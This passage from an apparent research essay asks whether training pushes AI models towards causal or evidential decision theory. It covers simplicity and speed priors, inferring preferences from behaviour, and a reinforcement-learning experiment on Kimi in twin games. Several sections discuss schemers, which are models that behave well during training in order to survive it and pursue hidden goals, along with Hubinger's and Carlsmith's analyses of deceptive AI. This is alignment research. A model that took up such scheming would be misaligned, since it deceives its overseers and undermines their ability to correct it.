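Another commenter noticed that Hubinger's proof uses nothing specific to deception, so it works equally well for any other property of a policy. The proof doesn't use the assumption about learning either. It needs only a set of tasks whose smallest adequate circuit has the property on at least one task. The converse is trivial, since a single task is a set with one member, so the two claims are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said that the story about learning gives a reason to believe the premises for deception, and that he would be much less confident in them for other properties.

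Suppose the property is "chooses evidentially", meaning that in some state the policy takes the act recommended by EDT when CDT recommends a different one. The result is then that if the smallest adequate circuit for a set of tasks chooses evidentially in one of them, there is a single task whose smallest adequate circuit chooses evidentially. The result is equally valid for "chooses causally". The same circuit can have both properties, for example by cooperating with a twin in one game and defecting in another.

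These are existence claims, and they assign no probability to either procedure. They don't establish how many tasks have such a circuit or whether a developer will ever train on one of those tasks. They are also easy to satisfy if any task is allowed. The smallest adequate circuit will cooperate with a twin if the task's reward for cooperating is high enough, and it will defect if the task rewards defection. Hubinger's result is interesting because it doesn't require tasks that call for deception. A comparable result about decision procedures would need tasks that reward causal and evidential choices equally.

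On such tasks, the circuit's choice would depend on which policy its inner learner reached first. If the learner tried short policies first, the choice would depend on whether CDT or EDT has the shorter description in the learner's internal language. Nobody knows what language such a learner would use, and changing the language earlier reversed which theory had the shorter description.

A circuit may also cooperate by accident if the required performance is below the maximum. Suppose a twin game is one of 1,000 equally likely tasks, each worth at most one point, and the circuit has to average 0.99. It can fail ten tasks completely, so it may save gates by ignoring the twin game. It might then cooperate only because its gates for other tasks happen to output "cooperate" on that input. It would test positive for evidential choice despite containing no evidential reasoning.

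### What CDT and EDT cost to run

The twin prisoner's dilemma is small enough that we can count every addition, multiplication, division and comparison in a straightforward calculation. As before, the twins share a disposition, either cooperative or uncooperative, and the payoffs for each combination of act and disposition are already in memory. The number "in sequence" is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the result of the one before it.

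| Probabilities in memory | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Each disposition, and each act given the disposition | 7 operations, 3 in sequence | 15 operations, 5 in sequence |
| Each act, and each disposition given the act | 13 operations, 5 in sequence | 7 operations, 3 in sequence |

As with the two programming languages, each procedure requires less computation when the network already stores the probabilities it needs than when the network has to calculate them from other probabilities.

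The difference is tiny in both cases. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters performs roughly two trillion operations for each token, the word or part of a word that it produces in one step, so eight extra operations would add about four trillionths to the total. For serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models that ranged from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Two more steps would be about a twentieth of a percent of the lowest limit.

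Realistic world models have many more variables, but there is no general reason why either theory should become intractable while the other stays manageable. An intervention removes arrows from a causal graph, which can't increase the graph's treewidth, a measure of how tangled it is. The running time of standard methods grows exponentially with treewidth. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) reaches a related conclusion about counterfactual questions, which concern what would have happened if something had been different. These questions need a graph that covers both the real and the imagined world, and its treewidth is at most twice the original plus one. So if ordinary questions are tractable on a fully specified causal model, counterfactual ones are too, though they may take longer. For example, treewidth could rise from 5 to 11, which for yes/no variables means up to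 about 2^6 = 64 times as much work.

Choosing a whole policy can take much more computation than choosing an act. With two acts and 20 possible observations, there are 2^20 policies, or about a million, whereas CDT and EDT compare only two acts. The policy program in the statistical language was only 4 bits longer than the EDT program. But if it evaluates every policy separately, it takes about 2^19 times as long, which a speed prior of the kind that Filan and colleagues study would count as another 19 bits. Counting steps could therefore make updateless reasoning look extravagant even when its program length makes it look natural.

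All these counts assume that the network carries out the calculation each time it chooses. It might instead store the conclusion, for instance by defecting directly whenever it recognises a prisoner's dilemma. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), an anonymous post, argues that storing a useful fact generally takes less computation than working it out each time, because a search considers several other candidates first. The post applies this to a schemer, which would have to keep rediscovering that it should behave well in training, but the argument fits any conclusion that a network needs often. The author describes the argument as a vague intuition.

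Once a network stores its conclusions, the computation it needs depends on what it has to recognise before responding. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, EDT's stored response requires checking whether the other player is a copy, while CDT's does not. But a network could also store the average result that has followed each act and pick the act with the higher average. This crude evidential rule needs one comparison and no information about causes, while a causal agent would have to correct the averages for anything that influenced both the act and the result. Which theory's stored response needs less computation therefore depends on the problem.

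A stored response may also be wrong in situations absent from training. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of spheres bouncing in a box. If spheres collide only with close neighbours during training, a fast program will check only for those collisions, and it will fail once the spheres start to mix. Similarly, if a network never meets a copy of itself during training, checking for one would use computation without improving its training performance. Its behaviour in a twin game would come from a shortcut that worked elsewhere, and might not match either theory on a wider range of problems.

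### How slowness can matter in training

Ordinary training has no obvious counterpart to a speed prior. As the anonymous post notes, a network runs a fixed number of layers, so producing one token takes the same computation whether its parameters implement a long calculation or a short one. Training doesn't automatically remove useless gates or reward a network for finishing its reasoning in layer 30 instead of layer 60.

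Extra reasoning can still lower reward by taking up capacity that the network needs for the task. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the possibility that gradient descent favours fast procedures even when they earn no more reward. Only such a preference would be an inductive bias as defined earlier. Lost reward creates a selection pressure, whose strength depends on the size of the loss and how strongly training optimises for reward.

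Carlsmith estimates the size of this loss for a schemer. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to behave well takes at least ten steps, and the schemer can't start on the task until it has decided, it loses about 0.1% of the computation it could have spent on earning reward. His upper estimate of what a simpler goal saves is 0.0001% of the schemer's parameters. He therefore guesses that the loss of speed outweighs the gain in simplicity. He calls the calculation hazy and says it may not apply if the network can do the extra reasoning in parallel or remember its decision.

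The same estimate for CDT and EDT would give two extra steps, or 0.02%, if the network did the calculation before everything else. That is probably too high, since most tasks give the network no reason to do the calculation. Carlsmith thinks even the differences he estimates could easily disappear in the noise from other choices, such as how early developers stop training or how much space they give a model to write out its reasoning.

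Speed is most likely to affect a current model's choice of procedure through written reasoning, because developers can penalise the length of that reasoning directly. The reinforcement learning formula given earlier multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β). Suppose a model starts with odds of four to one in favour of evidential reasoning, which takes 20 more tokens than causal reasoning, and each token reduces the reward by 0.001. The evidential answer then receives 0.02 less reward. Its odds fall to about 3.3 to one if β is 0.1, but to about 0.54 to one if β is 0.01, which makes the causal answer more likely. Whether the same difference in length changes the model's more likely answer therefore depends on settings that the developers choose.

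This pressure acts only on reasoning the model does during training. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, distinguishes penalizing the most computation a program can use on any input from penalizing its average over the training tasks. He prefers the average for preventing deception, because a program can stay within a limit on the maximum and still misbehave on easy inputs. But a penalty on the average hardly affects reasoning about rare cases. If twin games make up one task in a million, a procedure that takes 1,000 extra steps in them adds only a thousandth of a step to the average. A check for copies that ran on every task would add more, even if it took only one step.

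Colognese also describes ways to build pressure for speed into training. Developers could start by allowing a network only a few passes per task, and add more only if it performs badly. They could also attach outputs to earlier layers and reward the network for answering sooner. With either method, the preference for speed would come from the training design, so a forecast would have to estimate the strength of that preference from the design.

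Strengthening the preference for small networks would also affect what else the network learns. *Musings on the Speed Prior* cites evidence that networks generalise especially badly when they are only just large enough to fit their training data, and a strong preference for small networks would produce networks of about that size. But the post adds that this evidence concerns total size, and that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. Penalising depth might therefore harm generalisation less, but it would also do less to discourage reasoning that can run in parallel.

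Depth sets a firm limit on what a network can do before it outputs any text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve some planning problems, so a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning while producing a single token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) uses a related measure of how much computation a model can do in sequence without passing through readable text. In models with public weights, this measure depends mostly on the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Developers can calculate it before training begins, and by definition ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change it.

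Such a limit rules out procedures that need too many steps, but does not favor any of the procedures that fit. The short calculations for CDT and EDT fit easily, whereas a search through a million policies one after another would not. A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps or by storing conclusions from earlier work. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that once a model can store a conclusion, the speed penalty falls to the time needed to look it up. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could work out once, at length, how to treat its copies, and afterwards follow its note as quickly as any other stored response.

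## One pattern of behaviour, several possible procedures

An observer who knew what a network would do in every possible situation might still not know how it decides, because different combinations of beliefs, values and decision rules can produce the same choices. Choosing the combination with the shortest description doesn't reliably identify the one the network uses.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

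Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a result of this kind about people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether a machine could work out what a person wants by watching that person's behaviour. In their model, a policy π gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function R represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

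Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and output π anyway. A preference for short descriptions might seem to rule out such tricks, but some of them are very short. For a policy of cooperating with copies, Armstrong and Mindermann's three "degenerate" splits would be:

- The planner ignores its reward function and follows the policy, and the reward is zero everywhere. The agent cooperates but wants nothing.
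- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. The agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. The agent always does what it least wants to do.

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy. A few more instructions then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If these two steps take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. For example, if c = 30 and the shortest compatible pair is 1,000,000 bits long, each degenerate pair is at most 1,000,030 bits long. The proof assumes a language in which c is small, and a rigged language could make the intended pair the shortest.

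Another short step reverses the sign of the reward in any pair and has the planner reverse it back. A sensible account of someone's preferences is therefore about as long as one with every preference reversed. Even a small difference in length would matter under a literal simplicity prior, but the proof doesn't determine which account is shorter.

Counting running time doesn't help either. The planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself, so a speed prior also ranks it highly.

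### Is the intended split longer?

The degenerate splits are a problem for Occam's razor only if the intended split isn't clearly shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer, and they give three reasons:

- The intended pair has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
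- Judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions. Choosing one set of judgements takes information that the policy doesn't contain.
- People have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for getting from behaviour to preferences.

One objection is that these reasons show only that the intended pair is complicated, and human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might work by representing what they want and how they pursue it. The degenerate pairs would then have to include that program, which would make them slightly longer than the intended pair.

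A defender of the conjecture can reply that the intended pair determines the person's biases as well as their behaviour. The pair can be as short as the behaviour alone only if a short program can derive the biases from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. This leaves the conjecture plausible but unproved. The objection also depends on the substantial assumption that the shortest program contains separate parts for wanting and planning. Hubinger's sum of world model, optimisation procedure and goal rests on a similar assumption about networks.

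Another objection is that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it has worked well. One could also split the history of the universe into empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event. But the two cases differ in what the split is for. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can use any split that gives the right predictions. The choice matters to someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences, or to developers who want to know what a network will do after they change its beliefs but not its values.

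### Beliefs are hidden too

Armstrong and Mindermann separate planning from reward, but a decision also depends on beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy as the result of rewards, beliefs and a discount factor, the weight an agent gives to the future. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover all three from the policy. Even the rewards alone can have more unknowns than the policy can determine. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, there are 30 rewards, but the policy contains only 20 independent numbers because the probabilities in each situation sum to one.

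Researchers get around this by assuming that they know some of the parts. They can assume that a player's reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and try to infer the player's beliefs, or they can assume that the beliefs are accurate and try to infer the rewards. Either way, they need a model of how the agent turns beliefs and rewards into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of this kind will be completely accurate. Someone trying to find out whether an agent follows CDT or EDT can't assume such a model, since it includes the decision procedure.

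Beliefs can be ambiguous even when the decision rule is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned the exact effects of both. Treatment A gives a good outcome 40% of the time and treatment B 60% of the time. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two causal models fit all the earlier data equally well but disagree about these patients:

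| Model inside the AI | Treatment A works | Treatment B works | AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer who has seen only the earlier data can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one option. The condition is more likely to hold if the new circumstances were already common in the data. Ordinary training tasks rarely involve copies, so the condition is less likely to hold for predictions about them.

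### What looking inside can add

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show how evidence beyond behaviour could help. Alice is playing against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. Two opposite goals could lead her to make this call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

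An observer could distinguish the two versions of Alice by examining her algorithm, because one version calculates from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. This works only if the observer correctly identifies what each part of the algorithm represents, and the parts of a neural network have no labels.

Several explanations can also fit a network's internal workings. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested common standards for explaining networks in terms of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. It found that more than one circuit could perfectly reproduce a network's behaviour, and that more than one algorithm could perfectly match its internal computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuit-level explanations change with defensible choices about how to do the analysis.

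Internal evidence can still rule out some explanations. If researchers could find and lower a network's estimate of how likely its copy is to match its choice, they could see whether the network stopped cooperating. An EDT agent would stop if the estimate fell far enough, but an agent that cooperates because it cares about its copy would not.

### Four reasons to cooperate with a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the Kimi note, cooperating costs the player one point and gives the copy two. An agent that cooperates could be any of these:

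- **An EDT agent.** It treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's.
- **A CDT agent that suspects it is a simulation.** It thinks that someone may be simulating it to determine the copy's move. If so, its choice causes that move. It must also care about the original player's points even if it is the simulation.
- **A CDT agent that values the copy's points.** It pays one point to give two because it cares about the copy.
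- **An agent with a habit.** It cooperates whenever it recognises a copy, without weighing anything.

Changing the payoffs is not enough to tell them all apart. Suppose cooperating takes C points from the player and gives the copy B points, and the EDT agent thinks its copy will match its choice with probability 0.9. Cooperating is then worth 0.9B − C and defecting is worth 0.1B, so the agent cooperates if 0.8B > C. A CDT agent that values each of the copy's points at 0.8 of its own also cooperates if 0.8B > C.

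Reasoning about the simulation can give the same result. Suppose the copy's move comes from simulating the agent with probability 0.8, and otherwise from a coin toss. The copy's move then matches the agent's 90% of the time. There are 0.8 expected simulations for each original, so the agent might put the probability that it is a simulation at 0.8/1.8, or 4/9. Cooperating gains B points if it is a simulation and loses C points if it is the original, so cooperating is worthwhile if (4/9)B > (5/9)C, which again simplifies to 0.8B > C. These three agents would therefore make the same choice whatever the values of B and C.

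Changing the correlation or the agent's information does separate them:

| Change to the game | EDT | CDT, suspects a simulation | CDT, values the copy's points | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A coin toss decides the copy's move | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The agent learns it is not a simulation, but the correlation remains | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
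| Cooperating costs 3 points instead of 1 | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

Another useful change is to show the agent its copy's move before it chooses. MacDermott and colleagues explain that EDT agrees with CDT in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem because the agent can already see the prediction, so its choice is no longer evidence about what was predicted. For the same reason, an EDT agent that sees its copy cooperate should defect and take two points instead of one.

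A CDT agent that suspects it is being simulated may react differently, because what it sees could be part of the simulation. Suppose it sees the million dollars in the transparent box and thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor is simulating it. Leaving the thousand behind gains the original player $999,000 if this is a simulation and costs $1,000 if it isn't. The expected gain is $499,000, so this agent leaves the thousand, while an EDT agent takes it.

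These tests work only if the agent believes what it is told. Each explanation can also be adjusted to fit the results. For example, a habit might apply only when cooperating means giving up little. An agent might also care about others in proportion to how closely their choices match its own, which in this game would make it behave exactly like an EDT agent at every level of correlation. If a model is asked for its reasons, its answer is also behaviour that needs interpreting.

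### When altered beliefs make CDT choose the best policy

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study how far the simulation idea extends. They ask when a CDT agent can accept the policy that is best in advance, meaning the one with the highest expected utility, counting everything that depends on the policy. The agent can change only its self-locating beliefs, its beliefs about which of several possible situations it is in.

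The probability an agent should give to being a simulation is disputed even in simple cases. Cooper and colleagues describe a Newcomb predictor that flips a coin, then simulates the player on tails and guesses at random on heads, so it is right 75% of the time. Under a view called halfing, the agent should give a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation. Under the rival view, thirding, it should give 1/3, because the original on heads, the original on tails and the simulation are equally common on average. The 4/9 in the twin game also came from thirding, and halfing would make it 0.4. If cooperating meant giving up 1.5 points, the agent would then defect, although cooperating would be better when judged in advance.

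The main results concern ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if a CDT agent that expects to follow it sees no benefit in departing from it. Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs make the best policy ratifiable under several conditions:

- **The other party's behaviour is equivalent to simulating the agent a fixed number of times and responding to the results.** This is possible exactly when its action probabilities are polynomials in the agent's own, written without negative coefficients. For example, p² is the probability that two simulations both cooperate.
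- **Its behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy, in the sense that it has a derivative.** The beliefs then only need to capture how the other party would respond to small changes in the policy.

If the other party's behaviour is merely continuous, a weaker result holds. One can approximate that behaviour with more and more simulations, and some sequence of policies that are ratifiable in the approximations approaches the best policies for the real problem.

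Nobody has to run a simulation, because Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, including a prediction. An agent with such beliefs could keep cooperating after learning that nobody had simulated it, so the table's row on simulation picks out only agents that take the simulation literally. The agent may even have to ignore visible differences between itself and whatever it identifies with. If twins each rule out being the other because their shoes are different colours, CDT can again fail to reach the best policy.

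A ratifiable policy need not be a good one. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice with no memory of the first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Theodora's behaviour is equivalent to running three simulations of Dorothea before each decision and following the majority with probability 5/6. There are six simulations for one original, so Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation. Three policies are then ratifiable:

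| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected utility in advance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| About 36% | 1.68 |
| About 88% | 2.19 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy available, and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst. A CDT agent with these beliefs can choose the best policy but won't necessarily do so.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that the approach fails for some problems in which the other party's behaviour can jump as the agent's policy changes. In those problems, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy ratifiable. Beliefs are "reasonable" here if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, believes that its act makes the same act by that copy more likely, and gives no probability to being in a situation that can't occur.

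The approach can also fail if copies can't randomise independently. In another example, an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the simulation and the original always make the same choice, the best policy is to take neither box. But a CDT agent that expects to follow this policy thinks each box has an even chance of containing $3, so if it might be the original, it prefers to pay $1 for a box with an expected value of $1.50.

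### Where the procedure ends

The three calculating agents in the twin game all cooperate when 0.8B > C, but each gets the 0.8 from a different source. The EDT agent derives it from the correlation, the agent that suspects a simulation derives it from beliefs about where it is, and the agent that cares about its copy has it in its values. The agent with a habit doesn't use the number.

The length of "the decision procedure" therefore depends on what one counts as part of it. In the causal language used earlier, the CDT program was 88 bits shorter than the EDT program. But a CDT agent that cooperates with its twin also needs unusual beliefs or values. If those added 90 bits to its world model or goal, the whole agent would be longer than an EDT agent with ordinary beliefs and values, even though its decision rule would still be 88 bits shorter.

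Comparing total lengths avoids the mistake of leaving those bits out. It is also more relevant to training, which adjusts all the parameters together. But the total still depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. Whatever the network does, an account that contains only a stored policy, with no beliefs or values, will be within a few instructions of the shortest.

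## How the training setup favours causal or evidential choice

The argument from description length assumes that several decision procedures fit the training data equally well. This usually holds for ordinary tasks, but it may not hold for games between copies of a model. If developers reward a model for its results in such games, the rewards push it towards either causal or evidential choice, depending on how the developers compute the score.

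### Selection by behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to weigh such a push against a prior. It treats a model's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions, sometimes only in certain contexts. One example is a circuit that makes an AI grab trash when it sees some nearby. If grabbing trash earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuit. In general, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to select that pattern.

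Selection for reward often leaves several possible kinds of model, because each could earn the maximum reward. A model might seek reward for its own sake, or it might be a schemer, which seeks reward to survive training and bring about some distant outcome. It might also have a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris call the other factors that decide between these "implicit priors". They include simplicity, the number of possible variants, speed, and habits from pretraining. These factors can conflict, for instance when the number of variants favours schemers over reward-seekers, while speed favours reward-seekers over schemers and may favour the patchwork over both.

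Mallen and Shlegeris compare the result to Bayesian inference, in which a forecast combines the prior with the evidence. Training doesn't optimise behaviour hard enough to justify predicting whichever pattern selection favours most. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without exploiting flaws in the reward because they never tried to, and selection can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs.

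When CDT and EDT recommend the same act, training reinforces both equally, so which one the model learns depends on the prior. When they recommend different acts, selection during training can override the prior, because a modest number of relevant examples is enough to outweigh a plausible advantage in description length. Developers add another round of selection when they test a model before release and change its training if they dislike the results.

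Mallen has since stressed that this framework leaves out an AI's reflection, which might be the main cause of its motivations. Motivations may also keep changing after release, especially if AIs gain better memory and communicate more with one another. A model that thought about decision theory at length might therefore adopt a procedure that no one would have predicted from its rewards or pretraining.

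### What value-based learners settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose environment responds to their policy as well as to their individual acts. One example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may well look better. But if every car of that type always drives carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys get slower and some of the safety benefit disappears.

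The learners in their analysis are value-based. They keep an estimate of the reward that follows each act in each situation, and they increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's own probability of taking only that box. The full box is worth 10 and the visible one 5, which gives these averages:

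- Taking one box earns 10p.
- Taking both boxes earns 10p + 5.
- The policy as a whole earns p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

At any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 5 more, so the learner's estimates favour it and p falls. As p falls, the policy as a whole earns less. The learner ends up taking both boxes every time and earning 5, although it would earn 10 if it always took one box.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always picks an act with the highest estimate, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if no other act would do better while the agent follows it. The only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes. The proof does not use description length, so the result would hold even if EDT had a much shorter program than CDT.

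The result requires the learner to keep trying every act. A learner that early on stops taking both boxes can continue to take one forever, because it never finds out that taking both gives an extra 5. This matters for a pretrained model that already cooperates with its copies almost every time.

Several policies can also be ratifiable at once. In another of their games, the agent and an opponent who follows the same policy each choose *a* or *b*. They get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. If both choose *a* with probability p, then *a* is worth 2p to the agent and *b* is worth 1 − p, so *a* is worth more only when p is above one third. A learner that starts with p below one third will tend to settle on *b*, although both players would get twice as much if they settled on *a*. Both outcomes are ratifiable, and the learner's starting value of p determines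 which one it reaches.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits there. Choosing by a fair coin toss is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But one common type of learner always puts nearly all its probability on whichever act currently looks best, so it can't settle on a coin toss.

### The effect that ordinary updates leave out

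Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of acts directly. Bell and colleagues leave these methods for future work, but the twin prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to work through. Suppose the player cooperates with probability p and the copy with probability r. Cooperating costs the player one point, and the copy's cooperation brings two, so the player's expected score is

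2r − p

An ordinary update treats the copy as part of the environment. It holds the copy's probability of cooperating, r, fixed and considers only how the score, 2r − p, changes with the model's own probability of cooperating, p. Raising p lowers the score, so the update makes cooperation less likely. But the copy has the same weights, so r changes with p. If the update accounted for this by setting r = p, the score would be 2p − p = p, and the update would make cooperation more likely.

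Readers of the Kimi note debated how widely this applies. One suggested that PPO, a common policy-gradient method, produces agents that follow evidential decision theory instead. After discussion, the reader agreed that PPO favours causal choices when the reward comes directly from the game's payoffs.

Methods that score whole policies do count the copy's response. Bell and colleagues describe earlier work in which learners assigned values to policies instead of acts and usually converged to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. Several readers of the Kimi note mentioned evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly altered versions of a network's weights and moves towards the versions that score well.

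Suppose one version cooperates 60% of the time and another 40%. If each plays an exact copy of itself, they score 0.6 and 0.4, and training moves towards cooperation. If each plays an opponent drawn at random from the two versions, the opponent cooperates half the time. The first version then scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the second scores 0.6, so training moves towards defection. Changing the opponent reverses the direction of training even though the method and payoffs stay the same.

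Scoring whole policies can also favour a decision procedure other than EDT. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once safe. Once safe, an EDT agent doesn't pay, because paying is no longer evidence that it will be rescued. But policies that pay get rescued more often, so one reader expected evolution strategies to produce an agent that pays, as an updateless agent would.

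### Scoring 16 copies of Kimi

The August 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6 tested whether rewards in twin games would change the model's views about decision theory in general. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single game between twins. In one, two market stalls either hold or slash their prices. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

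Training lasted 70 steps. At each step Kimi produced 16 answers to every prompt, for a total of 35,840 answers over the run. The training software scored each answer by its average result against the other 15 answers to the same prompt. It then subtracted the group's average score and reinforced answers that scored above it.

Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers cooperate:

- Each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −1/15.
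- Each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so it scores (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 16/15.
- The group's average is 1/2.

With these payoffs, a defector scores 17/15 points more than a cooperator in any group that contains both. When 8 of the 16 cooperate, defectors are 17/30 above the average and cooperators are 17/30 below it, so training reinforces defection. In half of the prompts, the reward for exploiting a cooperator was 10 instead of 2, which widens the gap to 81/15 points for the same split.

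Now suppose the software scores each answer against a copy forced to make the same move. Every cooperator then earns 1 and every defector earns 0. The average is still 1/2, but training now reinforces cooperation. A reader of Alex Mallen's 2026 post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described one way to make both copies always choose alike, by fixing the randomness, and noted that this would depart from normal practice.

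| Opponent | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other 15 answers | −1/15 | 16/15 | Defection |
| A copy forced to match | 1 | 0 | Cooperation |

The lengths of the CDT and EDT programs do not change between the two rows, so someone who knew those lengths exactly but didn't know the scoring rule could not predict which choice training would reinforce. Developers could also mix the two scoring rules. If they used the forced copy for a fraction m of the score, cooperation would score higher when m > (1 − m) × 17/15, or m > 17/32 (about 53%).

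Kimi's average reward fell during training. Under the original payoffs, the average score in a large group equals the fraction that cooperates, so it approaches zero as the model learns to defect. The trained model would still do better than the original against the same opponents, as one reply pointed out to a reader who thought the algorithm must be badly broken. Standard reinforcement learning improves a policy with the other copies held fixed, which doesn't guarantee that the copies do better as a group.

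If all 16 answers cooperate, they all score 1, so the software has nothing to reinforce. As a defence, the researchers therefore suggest teaching the model to follow the policy it would selfishly want every instance to follow. Under the original payoffs, that policy is to always cooperate. But if exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points, a shared policy of cooperating with probability p earns 3p − 2p² on average, which is highest at p = 3/4. A quarter of the answers would then defect, and training would reinforce them.

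### What changed in Kimi's answers

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory, based on 1,000 samples. Kimi also answered 130 questions about attitudes from the DTBench benchmark before and after training. Each answer can agree with EDT only, with CDT only, with both or with neither. Twenty-four answers changed from EDT only to CDT only, and 2 changed the other way. The net shift of 22 answers was about 32% of those that had originally agreed with EDT only. One more answer changed from neither to CDT only.

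Of those 24 questions, 3 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating is worthwhile only if the others cooperate too) and 3 were abstract. The change therefore spread well beyond the game Kimi was trained on.

It's less clear what spread. One reader noted that people generally associate CDT with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas, so a model trained to defect might start to speak well of CDT without using it for anything else. Kimi's opinions also depended on the wording of the question. It said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, a forum where FDT and UDT are popular, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi said no all 20 times both before and after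 training.

Consistent defection wouldn't prove that a model follows CDT either. The researchers show that an EDT agent cooperates exactly when its uncertainty about its own cooperation rate accounts for more than half of the variance in its act. If the agent's average estimate of that rate is 50%, its act has a variance of 0.25, so its beliefs about the rate need a variance above 0.125. Treating every rate as equally likely gives a variance of only 1/12, or about 0.083, so an EDT agent with those beliefs defects. Training would reinforce its defection exactly as it reinforces a CDT agent's.

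The researchers are cautious about applying the result to commercial models. They think developers are very unlikely to train such models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Similar pressure might arise in other multi-agent training. It could be much weaker and noisier there, although the total amount of training could be far larger. The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in realistic training. They also think developers might easily override it by training directly for the views they want.

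### Other sources of reward

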